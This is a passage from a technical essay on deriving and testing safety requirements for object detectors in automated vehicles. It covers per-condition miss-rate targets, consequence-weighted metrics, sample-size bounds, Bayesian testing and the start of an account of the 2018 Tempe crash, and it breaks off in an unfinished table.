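Each column leads to a requirement. Up to the first limit, a network must be as accurate on altered images as on the originals. Up to the second limit, its answers for the original and altered images must match as often as they do when the change is barely visible. Developers can test the second requirement without labelled images. The two limits can differ because people may change some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, which leaves their accuracy the same.

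None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but some came close. Random noise reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, from 99.5% to 99.1%. The losses were larger on a second set of small, blurry images, where one network dropped from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. People also tolerated less damage to these images, with a limit of 0.61 for frost instead of 0.84. The limits therefore apply only to images of similar quality, and a carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with its own cameras.

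These requirements limit how much a network's performance drops when images are altered, but not how often it is wrong. Hu and colleagues illustrate the first requirement with a network that satisfies it by recognising a third of clear images and a third of altered ones. ResNet50 fails the same requirement although its accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point, yet it is clearly the better network for a pedestrian.

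The limits also depend on the number of participants. With more participants, a smaller decline becomes statistically significant, so the tolerated damage shrinks even though human eyesight has not changed.

Above all, the method does not refer to any hazard. Singh and colleagues made this point about an earlier version, which uses human performance as a benchmark instead of breaking down the requirements on the whole system. Deciding within 200 milliseconds whether a photograph contains a car has little in common with driving, in which a person watches the road continuously, judges distances and slows down when it is hard to see. Matching human recognition in fog would not make a car safe if it drove through fog faster than a person would. A human benchmark for the whole system, such as the crash rate of careful drivers, takes these parts of driving into account.

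The human limits could still help a team choose test images. The team could derive the permitted miss rate from the hazard and then require the detector to meet it on every kind of image in which people can still recognise a car. The team then couldn't dismiss a frosty or badly lit image as too difficult. Hu and colleagues found that two existing collections of altered test images don't match the human range. Both include stronger changes in brightness than people tolerate, and the one with the sharper images doesn't reach the human limits for frost, noise and blur.

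## Separate targets for classes, regions and driving conditions

A tolerable miss rate, whether engineers calculate it or find it by experiment, has to apply to some set of objects. If it applies to all objects together, a detector can meet it by doing well where errors are harmless. Suppose a team requires a recall of 95% and tests a detector on 10,000 images, each with one pedestrian.

| Pedestrians | Images | Missed | Miss rate |
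|---|---|---|---|
| Day, beyond 50 m | 5,000 | 150 | 3% |
| Day, within 50 m | 3,500 | 35 | 1% |
| Night, beyond 50 m | 1,000 | 165 | 16.5% |
| Night, within 50 m | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The detector passes, although it misses 30% of near pedestrians at night. Splitting the results by distance alone would not reveal this, because the detector misses only 185 of the 4,000 pedestrians within 50 metres, or 4.6%, which would satisfy SMIRK's limit of 7%. The team could also raise overall recall to 96% by finding another 100 distant pedestrians in daylight, but this would not make anyone safer at night.

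### Where a miss matters

A car has to react to a stationary obstacle before the remaining distance is shorter than the distance it needs to stop:

zone length = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

The reaction time includes the frames that the tracker and the confirmation rule use. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the zone is 28 metres long at 50 km/h and 83 metres at 100 km/h. On snow, the car might brake at only 3 metres per second squared, which extends the zone at 50 km/h to 46 metres. A fixed limit such as 50 metres is therefore longer than necessary in a town but too short on a fast road. The zone also needs a width because people move. The car takes about three seconds to stop from 50 km/h on a dry road, and someone walking at 2 metres per second covers 6 metres in that time.

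Mori, Storms and Peters (2023), in *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories*, extend this reasoning to moving vehicles on motorways. They separate the question of which objects a car has to perceive from the question of how well it has to perceive them, and answer only the first. An object is irrelevant if nothing it could do would limit the car's safe actions. When one car follows another, the car in front is relevant if the gap is smaller than

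v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2a

Here v₁ is the speed of the following car, v₂ that of the car in front, and t the reaction time of 1.5 seconds. The front car brakes at a = 10 metres per second squared, about the limit of friction, and the following car eventually brakes at b = 7. If both drive at 108 km/h, the front car is relevant if it is within 156 metres.

Much of that distance comes from one pessimistic assumption. Nothing specifies how the following car behaves before it reacts, so Mori and colleagues assume it accelerates at 10 metres per second squared for the whole 1.5 seconds, which hardly any car could do at that speed. If it held its speed instead, the zone would shrink to 64 metres.

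They applied the method to highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Vehicles ahead were relevant at distances of up to about 250 metres, and vehicles in other positions, such as those approaching from behind, at up to 400 metres. The recorded stretches are only about 420 metres long, so the true maximum may be greater. The sensors used to record one data set made specifically for motorways reach 250 metres. A carmaker that adopted these zones would have to buy better sensors, limit the car's speed or argue for milder assumptions.

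Mori and colleagues knew of no method for validating such zones, so they proposed one. Storms, Mori and Peters (2023) extended the zones to city streets in *SURE-Val* and then applied the method. They removed the supposedly irrelevant objects from the input of a program that predicts traffic movement, and checked whether its predictions changed. The results supported the relevance criteria. But the program imitates ordinary human driving, so this check is weakest for the rare manoeuvres that a worst-case zone is meant to cover.

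*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) later tested the motorway criteria on simulated accidents, with much less favourable results. The criteria flagged 80% of the pedestrians labelled critical, but only 9% of the pedestrians they flagged were labelled critical. Picking pedestrians at random would apparently have done about as well. The paper's own criterion for pedestrians was right in 96% of the cases it flagged, but it missed 55% of the pedestrians labelled critical. The labels come from other formulas and projected paths, so these figures measure agreement between methods, not danger.

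A zone that is too wide brings many harmless objects back into the average, and one that is too narrow leaves some dangerous misses without a target.

Counting misses inside a region can still expose problems quickly. *Safe Perception* (2022) did this for PointPillars, a widely used laser-based detector, and reports that changing the confidence threshold by only 0.1 made the detector miss a truck directly in front of the car. A requirement for a region should therefore state the confidence threshold at which it applies.

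### When the class matters

*Perception Simplex* (2022) argues that a car doesn't need to classify obstacles to avoid hitting them, because it has to stay out of the space they occupy, whatever they are. This is true of stationary obstacles, but if an obstacle is moving, the car has to predict which space it will occupy a few seconds later, and many planners use its class to do that.

Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist can cause the planner to miss a possible collision, as the motion models in the 2026 study of pedestrians show. A pedestrian may turn in any direction, so the area they can reach is a circle whose radius is speed times time. A cyclist's steering is limited to 22.5 degrees either way, which for this example we treat as a cone around the current course. Suppose someone is walking along the road at 1.4 metres per second, 3 metres to the side of the car's path. In three seconds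 they could walk 4.2 metres sideways, into the car's path. If the detector reports a cyclist, the planner calculates that they can move at most 1.6 metres sideways in that time, so it has no reason to slow the car.

The opposite mistake, reporting a cyclist as a pedestrian, is often harmless. If the planner uses the measured speed, the circle contains every path in the cone. But if the planner assumes a fast walking pace of 2.8 metres per second for all pedestrians, the circle's radius after three seconds is only 8.4 metres, while a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second travels 15 metres in that time.

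A single limit on confusion between cyclists and pedestrians would be too strict for errors in one direction or too loose for errors in the other. Developers should limit the confusions that make the predicted area too small. They could also give every small moving object the largest plausible area. This would remove the need to classify these objects but cause more braking.

Classes also differ in how badly a collision hurts someone. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, use a model fitted to records of real pedestrian accidents, in which

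probability of death = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(8.0941 − 0.0012V² − 0.0525A))

where V is the car's speed, apparently in km/h, and A is the pedestrian's age. At 50 km/h this gives 5% for a 40-year-old and 24% for a 75-year-old. At 30 km/h the figures are 0.7% and 4%. If the acceptance criterion limits deaths, each missed 75-year-old at 50 km/h uses up five times as much of the budget as each missed 40-year-old. Equal miss rates for the two groups therefore don't mean equal risk.

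### Scores that weight errors by consequence

Some researchers put these differences into a single score instead of setting many separate limits. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) proposes, in essence,

safety-weighted recall = total weight of detected objects ÷ total weight of all real objects

*Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) weights each object by combining three scores: one for its distance, one for whether its path leads to a collision and one for the time until then. The weighted score is still an average, so it can hide the same gap. If each near pedestrian in the first table counts ten times as much as a distant one, the detector scores 95.3%, slightly more than before, because most of the near pedestrians appear in daylight.

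Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, let the worst miss dominate. Their score is

S = w_D × S_D + w_T × S_T

where S_D and S_T rate detection and tracking from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. In each frame, they multiply both ratings by a factor for the worst missed object on a possible collision course. It is 0.9 if a collision would do almost no harm, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a probable death. A second factor penalises late detection. In one scene from the KITTI recordings, a detector finds five of nine objects and reports nothing false, so its precision is 100%. One of the objects it misses is a cyclist whom the car could hit, and the score is 0.

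Volk and colleagues also compared complete detectors on KITTI. Faster-RCNN and RRC both had a recall of 73%, but their S_D scores were 0.46 and 0.69. Volk and colleagues take Faster-RCNN's low score as a sign that it missed or misplaced objects that matter for collisions. However, false positives could explain most of the difference. S_D is partly based on a measure that counts both false positives and misses, and Faster-RCNN's precision was 58%, against 86% for RRC. By the published formula, this difference in precision alone lowers S_D by about 0.2.

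Overall recall can also make a detector look much worse than it is. In a simulated country-road scene with only two objects, RRC had a recall of 14% but still scored 0.79, because the object that the detectors hardly ever found was too far away to matter. YOLOv3 had a recall of 60% in the same scene and scored 0.78.

EPSM gives even more weight to the worst errors. Its score for objects is

S = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) ÷ (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

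Here c is how critical an object is, and w is c multiplied by the severity of a collision if the detector misses the object. The worst case presumably comes first, although the paper describes sorting in increasing order. The test used simulated detectors on 4,995 frames of synthetic accident scenes. Recall averaged 95%, while the score averaged 0.70 and fell as low as 0.02. In one scene, a car approaches from the left and the detector never reports it. Over 28 frames, the score drops from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93.

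Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use physical units instead of a scale from 0 to 1. For an object moving at constant speed, the braking that a car needs is

braking = closing speed² ÷ (2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time))

With their reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 15 metres per second needs 4.4 metres per second squared if it first notices the vehicle 30 metres away, and 7.3 at 20 metres. For each missed object, the metric records the highest value during the miss, capped at 10. For each false object, it multiplies the average braking by the duration, which gives the speed that the car would lose for nothing. A third metric is the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear:

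steering = 2 × sideways distance ÷ time²

Kaul and colleagues applied these metrics to recordings from nuScenes and Argoverse 2. In one nuScenes scene, the detector missed the car directly ahead for 38 frames, or 19 seconds. The braking metric reached its cap of 10, but the steering metric reached only about 0.5 metres per second squared, which is a gentle lane change. With cars 1.8 metres wide and a margin of half a metre, that corresponds to moving 1.6 metres sideways in 2.5 seconds. The low steering value is no reason to tolerate the miss, because the metric doesn't account for whether the next lane is free, and a car won't steer around a vehicle it hasn't detected.

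The metrics for false objects distinguish detectors in a way that counting cannot. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer false tracks of cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but its false tracks lasted longer or required harder braking, and their total needless loss of speed was 50% greater.

Nobody has derived a threshold for any of these scores from a tolerable accident rate. A score between 0.4 and 0.6 is "good" on Volk and colleagues' scale and "bad" on EPSM's. EPSM also assumes that a pedestrian is unharmed if the probability of serious injury is below 50%. A 40-year-old hit at 30 km/h therefore counts as unharmed, even though EPSM's injury model puts the probability of serious injury at 34%.

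Kaul and colleagues count a missed object as critical when it would require braking of at least 4 metres per second squared, a limit based on the difference between comfortable and emergency braking. On nuScenes, roughly 90% of the missed cars that reach this limit are not in the ego vehicle's path. With a stricter test of whether a collision is possible, the number of critical misses falls from 2,946 to 47. They recommend using the metrics to find failures worth a closer look, not to certify safety.

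*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) checks its metric against the collision rate of a simulated car. This supports using the metric to choose between detectors. To turn it into a requirement, engineers would have to find the score at which collisions become rare enough, and repeat the work whenever the planner changes.

### A separate estimate for each condition

Czarnecki and Salay, who want error limits to vary with the driving scenario, list conditions that a specification for pedestrians might distinguish, among them light, partial concealment, clothing and crowding. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, supply the bookkeeping for this. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate estimate for each one. The evidence can come from tests or from cars in which the detector runs without influencing the driving. The estimate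 for a situation is

expected recall = (detected + 1) ÷ (detected + missed + 2)

The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards one half when there is little data. The method also reports an uncertainty of 2 ÷ (detected + missed + 2). If the weather is uncertain, each result counts partly towards several situations. An overall figure weights each situation by how often it occurs.

Herd and colleagues tested a YOLOv12 detector on the validation images of BDD100K, a large and varied collection of driving images. These are their results for detecting people.

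| Situation | Detected | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

Overall recall barely depends on the foggy images. If the detector had missed all 22 people in them, recall would have fallen by 0.02 percentage points. Weighting each situation's recall by its frequency gives the same overall figure, 65.3%, because the frequencies come from the same images. The weighted figure's uncertainty is also about 21 times that of the simple total. Weighting becomes useful when a car will drive somewhere with a different mix of conditions. If a tenth of the people it encounters appear in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest on clear days, the expected recall is 61%.

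Twenty-two people are enough to suggest a real weakness. If their results were independent, the true recall would very probably be below 50%, but several of them may have been standing together in the same image. The method's limits are clearer for trucks on foggy nights, where there was only one truck and the detector missed it. CUBICS still gives an expected recall of 33%. Herd and colleagues prefer this to a recall of zero based on one case, and they report its high uncertainty. For a safety requirement, though, a detector should get no credit for a situation in which it has never detected anything.

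Wrong weather labels can also distort the estimates. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved results from clear days into the foggy group, even a small share visibly raised that group's estimate. They also acknowledge that the method counts every miss equally, whether the person is close and in full view or far away and mostly hidden. Combining CUBICS with a relevance zone would fix this but multiply the number of groups.

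### What splitting costs

Four classes, three distances, three kinds of light and four kinds of weather make 144 cells. Each needs its own test data, and small samples force engineers to assume the worst, as with the 67 crowded frames in the stopped-car case. Each cell also needs a share of the risk budget:

sum over all cells of (share of encounters × probability of failure) ≤ allowed probability of failure

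Many sets of targets satisfy this. Suppose a car is allowed to fail to react to one pedestrian in 100,000, and meets 80% of pedestrians on clear days, 18% on clear nights and 2% in fog. The table compares three ways of setting the limits.

| Condition | A third of the budget each | Same limit everywhere | Average with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 150,000 |
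| Clear night | 1 in 54,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Fog | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

All three keep the average within the limit. If each condition gets a third of the budget, which seems fair, a pedestrian in fog is 40 times as likely to be overlooked as one on a clear day. The main objection to weighting by frequency is that the rarer a condition is, the more dangerous it may be.

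Using the same limit everywhere removes the difference, but the team then needs as many encounters in fog as it would for the whole domain, and has to drive about 50 times as far to meet them. It may also put its effort where it prevents fewer failures. Starting from the last column, improving fog from one failure in 20,000 to one in 100,000 prevents 0.8 failures per million encounters overall, while improving clear days from one in 150,000 to one in 200,000 prevents 1.3.

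The third column combines both ideas. The average has to stay within the budget, and no condition may exceed a failure rate of one in 20,000. A car that can't meet the cap in fog must not drive in fog, and this restriction is often easier to arrange than a better detector. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) applies a similar rule to sensors. It rejects a design that falls short in any required region around the vehicle, however good the design is elsewhere, though the thresholds are only illustrative.

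Averaging risk across weather conditions is easier to defend than averaging it across groups of people. Most pedestrians walk in fog now and then, so over a year they share the higher risk in fog, but a wheelchair user faces any higher risk to wheelchair users at every crossing. Suppose one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair and the car fails to react to one wheelchair user in 1,000. These failures use up only a fifth of the budget in the example, but each wheelchair user faces 100 times the permitted average risk in every encounter. A cap for such groups therefore has to apply however rare they are.

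Caps can't apply to every possible group, because a team that divides its data finely enough will always find a group in which the detector failed, such as a single truck in fog. The team should name the groups and conditions before testing and give a reason for each, such as a known sensor weakness or a risk that would otherwise fall on one group of people alone.

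## How much test data a target needs

A separate limit for fog or for wheelchair users is useful only if a team can show that its detector meets that limit. How much data this takes depends on how low the limit is, how sure the team wants to be, and how many independent units the data contain. A unit can be a single frame, an encounter or a whole recording.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a detector may fail in at most a share α of tests, and its true failure rate is exactly α. It passes each test with probability 1 − α, so it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. A team that accepts any detector with n passes and no failures therefore has this chance of accepting one that is no better than the limit. To keep that chance at or below δ, the team needs

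n ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln δ is almost exactly −3. For small α, ln(1 − α) is close to −α, so n is about 3/α. The table applies the formula to three kinds of limit, using encounter rates from earlier examples.

| Limit | Minimum tests without a failure | Equivalent driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per frame | 299 frames | 30 seconds at ten frames per second, if frames were independent |
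| 10⁻⁴ per encounter | 30,000 encounters | 375 hours at 80 encounters an hour, 300,000 hours at one every ten hours |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million hours | 34 years for 1,000 cars driving day and night |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more data, but dividing the limit by ten requires ten times as much. Failures during testing also increase the amount needed. For a limit of 0.01 at 95% confidence, the minimum rises from 299 tests with no failures to 473 with one and 628 with two.

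A detector that only just meets the limit will almost certainly fail such a test. One with half the permitted failure rate has a 22% chance of completing 299 tests without a failure, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. Developers therefore have to build a detector that performs much better than required, or plan a longer test that tolerates some failures.

### Rates too low to test

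Engineers faced this problem long before vehicles had learned components. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software with an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

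Correcting errors during testing doesn't shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli used the error records of six programs from an earlier experiment to extrapolate how the failure rate would fall with each correction. Finding just the last error that had to be corrected would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. Someone with no prior opinion who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another 1,000. To give it even odds of running for a billion hours, that person would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failing.

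Littlewood and Strigini do not consider such targets excessive. They cite a calculation that a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour still leaves a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The target may be reasonable, and the aircraft may even meet it, but nobody could know that until they had flown for a very long time.

Later sources agree. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* notes that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures, but not tightly enough for avionics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest integrity level, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

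One way to reduce the test data needed is to design the system so that it can rely on less reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear power, under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide any further reliability the system needs. By the zero-failure bound, testers can support a claim at that limit by running 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible.

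### Whether splitting the target helps

Allocation does something similar for a car or an aircraft. Component targets are far looser than system targets, so testing the components can be feasible even when testing the system is not. In the earlier pedestrian example, the car is allowed one collision per million hours, and showing directly that it meets this target would take 3 million hours of driving. If the car has two detectors that fail independently, each is allowed to miss three pedestrians in 1,000, and showing that a detector meets this target takes about 1,000 encounters.

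Testers can also run encounters faster than they occur. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that seldom receive an input but that testers can run quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, testing to their target would take 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, compared with more than a million years for one that receives ten a second. A detector processes many frames a second, but it rarely encounters a pedestrian in the car's path. If a simulator runs each encounter in ten seconds, 30,000 encounters take 83 hours. For the result to be reliable, the simulated images have to cause the same misses as real ones.

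A looser component target protects people only if the assumptions that link it to the system target are true. If the two detectors never miss the same pedestrian in 1,000 encounters, that shows only that they both miss in fewer than three encounters per 1,000. The car needs a shared miss rate of nine in a million, and showing that directly would take about 330,000 encounters without a shared miss.

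Butler and Finelli explain that this problem is hard to avoid because the probability of two components failing together adds directly to the system's failure probability, so it must be no higher than the system's target. In one of their examples, three programs vote, and rare joint failures make the system over 300 times more likely to fail than if the programs failed independently. A year of testing would most likely reveal none of these joint failures.

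Joint failures are common in practice. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) examines neural networks on simple classification problems, including networks trained to behave independently. It concludes that redundancy "does not necessarily provide a solution to the testing problem".

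Other links need evidence too. To claim that a driver recovers from 99% of the detector's failures, a team has to observe at least 299 failures and see the driver recover from every one. The team can stage these failures in a driving simulator, count encounters per hour in ordinary traffic, and measure stopping distances on a track. Splitting the target saves a lot of testing when the links are this easy to check. It saves little when a link is a claim that failures rarely coincide, because testing that claim takes about as many tests as the original target.

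### The sample size for the aircraft sign detector

Ganesh Pai's *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* includes a sample size for the network that detects no-entry signs. Its miss rate must be at most 0.1 in testing, and the budget allows a true rate of up to 0.124. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured rate is likely to be from the true one:

n ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

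Here ε is the largest error the team will tolerate in the measured rate, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Pai sets δ to 10⁻³ and ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. With these values, the test needs 26,393 independent images.

By the zero-failure bound, 23 images without a miss would show a miss rate below 0.124 at 95% confidence. But a network that misses one image in ten would pass that test only 9% of the time. Pai's much larger sample allows for some misses.

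The choice of half the gap, which Pai calls a margin of safety, has a strong effect on the sample size.

| Choice | Tolerated error ε | Independent images |
|---|---|---|
| Half the gap (published) | 0.012 | 26,393 |
| The whole gap | 0.024 | 6,599 |
| A quarter of the gap | 0.006 | 105,569 |
| Half the gap, with a required miss rate of 0.11 | 0.007 | about 78,000 |
| Half the gap, with a required miss rate of 0.05 | 0.037 | about 2,800 |

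The last two rows show that a stricter requirement can need less test data, because it leaves more room for measurement error. Pai also notes that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, since it holds for any distribution of errors. A normal approximation gives about 6,800 images for the published choices.

Each approach to a sign yields twelve images, so 26,393 images come from about 2,200 approaches. But images from the same approach are not independent, and if each approach counts as one unit, the same formula requires 26,393 approaches. Testing the budget directly, to show with 99.9% confidence that the system misses at most two alerts in 10,000 approaches, takes about 34,500 approaches without a missed alert. Counting the data correctly therefore removes most of the saving from testing images instead of approaches.

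### Frames or whole recordings

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) shows how much the choice of unit matters on real driving data. Patel and Jung built laser-based car detectors. Each detector combines four separately trained PointPillars networks and reports a car only if at least three of them find it. Two indicators measure the uncertainty of each report. One rises as the networks disagree more about the car's position and size, and the other rises as their average confidence falls. The system discards any report whose indicator is above a threshold.

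Their target sets a limit on wrong detections, meaning reports that don't match a labelled car closely enough. In each frame, they calculate the share of accepted reports that are wrong, and the average share over all frames must not exceed the limit. They fixed limits of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 in advance, along with two looser ones, 0.05 and 0.1, for exploration.

A threshold that meets the limit in one condition may not meet it in another. Patel and Jung therefore chose each threshold on data from one condition, with at most a 5% chance of choosing one that breaks the limit there, and tested it unchanged in a different condition. They did this in both directions between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between the KITTI and nuScenes collections, each with its own detector. The test is decisive if it shows whether the threshold meets the limit in the new condition.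 Otherwise, there is too little data, or the true value is too close to the limit to tell.

With two indicators, three limits and five random divisions of the data, this gave 240 outcomes. (No threshold passed the selection at 0.001 or 0.0001.)

| | Counted in frames | Counted in whole recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the nuScenes data | 6,019 | 150 |
| Units in the KITTI data | 3,769 | 45 |
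| Decisive outcomes out of 240 | 168 | 5 |

All five decisive outcomes in the right-hand column confirmed the loosest limit, 0.1. Patel and Jung argue that the recording is the correct unit unless someone shows that frames are independent. In nuScenes, neighbouring labelled frames show the same cars from nearly the same position.

The zero-failure bound explains why the recordings support so few conclusions. At a limit of 1%, a team needs at least 299 recordings to choose a threshold and 368 others to test it. The test needs more because it divides its 5% chance of error between wrongly confirming the limit and wrongly rejecting it. The total of 667 recordings for each condition is more than four times the size of the nuScenes set and almost 15 times that of the KITTI set. For rain, nuScenes has only 9 to 12 recordings in each part of the data. Even 12 recordings without a single wrong detection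 could only confirm a limit of about 26%.

Counting whole recordings may be too cautious. A standard approximation for grouped data is

effective units = frames ÷ (1 + (frames per recording − 1) × correlation)

With 40 frames per recording, the 6,019 nuScenes frames would be equivalent to about 1,200 independent units if the correlation between frames in the same recording were 0.1, and about 290 if it were 0.5. The 968 rain frames would be equivalent to fewer than 200 even at the lower correlation, which is too few for a limit of 0.01. Patel and Jung leave estimating the dependence to future work. They also warn that the effective number could be below 150, because several recordings may come from the same drive, with the same vehicle and weather.

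The frame counts are still useful as warnings, though without a guaranteed error rate. A threshold chosen on nuScenes exceeded the 0.01 limit on KITTI in all five splits of the data. No threshold transferred to rain clearly exceeded that limit, but at the 0.1 limit, one threshold's share of wrong detections rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. The usual score for how well an indicator separates correct from wrong detections rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, so a team that checked only this score would have missed the higher share of wrong detections.

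Transferred thresholds that met the strict limit of 0.01 kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A frame with no accepted reports counts as having no wrong ones, so a system can meet the limit by discarding nearly everything. Each correct report it discards is a car missing from the planner's input. Patel and Jung therefore ask for a second target on missed cars, which needs its own test.

The 29% is specific to these detectors. On nuScenes, the networks were trained for about half the usual time and found only 40% of the labelled cars, even before any threshold was applied. The limit of 0.01 is also not derived from a hazard, because Patel and Jung leave that calculation to the carmaker.

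### Recording rare conditions on purpose

A team can reduce the shortage by recording rare conditions more often than they occur in ordinary driving. Suppose the detector may fail in at most one foggy encounter in 20,000. Testing this takes 60,000 foggy encounters. If 2% of encounters happen in fog, the team would have to record 3 million encounters in ordinary driving to get that many. It would need far fewer in total if it sent cars out whenever fog was forecast.

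Such a data set no longer has the mix of conditions the car will meet, so the overall failure rate measured on it is a poor estimate of the rate on the road. The team can correct this by weighting each condition's result by how often the condition occurs in real driving, as CUBICS does. Dong and colleagues suggest weighting individual data points or adding synthetic data when developers have deliberately balanced a data set, and note that this may require expert knowledge or records from similar products.

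Weighting cannot correct a poor sample within a condition. Thousands of encounters recorded on one road during one foggy week all involve the same road, the same fog and perhaps many of the same people. The team would need to record in different places, seasons and densities of fog, so targeted recording takes longer than one would expect from the number of encounters alone.

The amount of test data needed also grows with the number of conditions. The 144 combinations of class, distance, light and weather in the earlier example would need 299 failure-free units each, or about 43,000 in total, to show that each meets a limit of 0.01. That gives 95% confidence in each result separately. For 95% confidence that all 144 results are right, the team has to divide the permitted 5% chance of error by 144, which raises the minimum to 793 units each, or about 114,000 in total.

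### Using evidence from before the test

Bayesian methods can reduce the amount of testing needed by using what a team already knows. But specifying a full prior distribution forces engineers to state beliefs they can't justify, and when the data contain few or no failures, those beliefs largely determine the result.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for less. Engineers state only how confident they are that the system already meets a development goal stricter than the requirement. The method then considers every prior distribution consistent with that statement and uses the least favourable one. If θ is the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, the number of failure-free tests needed for confidence c in a limit p is

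n ≥ ln[c(1 − θ) ÷ ((1 − c)θ)] ÷ ln[(1 − ε) ÷ (1 − p)]

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to miles of driving, but it works equally well for encounters. The table assumes a limit of 10⁻⁴ per encounter, a development goal of 10⁻⁵ and a required confidence of 95%.

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Failure-free encounters |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

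If the team is already 90% confident before testing that the component meets its target, the team needs little more than a quarter of the 30,000 encounters that the zero-failure bound requires. Starting at 50% confidence doesn't reduce that number, and starting at 95% removes the need to test, so where the prior confidence comes from matters more than the test.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the record of similar systems, on simulation, and on simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. The safety subsystems are the most convincing source, but they support confidence in the whole vehicle, not in the detector.

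A record of past successes builds confidence slowly. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development process has succeeded in all n of its past projects, someone with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight successes in eight projects. In the example, success means a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁵, and confirming that for one earlier product takes 300,000 encounters without a failure. A carmaker with eight similar products in long use might have such evidence, but a new company would not.

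The conservative method can also need more data than other methods. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier version of the same work, finds that it needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the others when testers have seen 43 deaths. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies conservative Bayesian reasoning to tests that may not be independent, a problem that also arises with frames from one recording.

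All these calculations apply to one fixed version of a system. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to updates, but engineers then have to justify a belief about how the new failure rate relates to the old one. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad correction can make software worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failures can show that it hasn't. Retraining can change a detector's output on every image, including those it used to get right. If the developers retrain it on the recordings that exposed its failures, they need new recordings for the next test.

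## Evidence from accidents and from engineers

Even a very large test counts only the errors listed in the requirement. Accident investigations can reveal errors that no requirement covered, and one fatal crash of a self-driving test car is documented in enough detail to check several of the assumptions behind the numbers.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The car, which had a laser scanner, radars and cameras, was travelling at about 71 km/h when the radar first detected the woman, 107 metres away and 5.6 seconds before impact.

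| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
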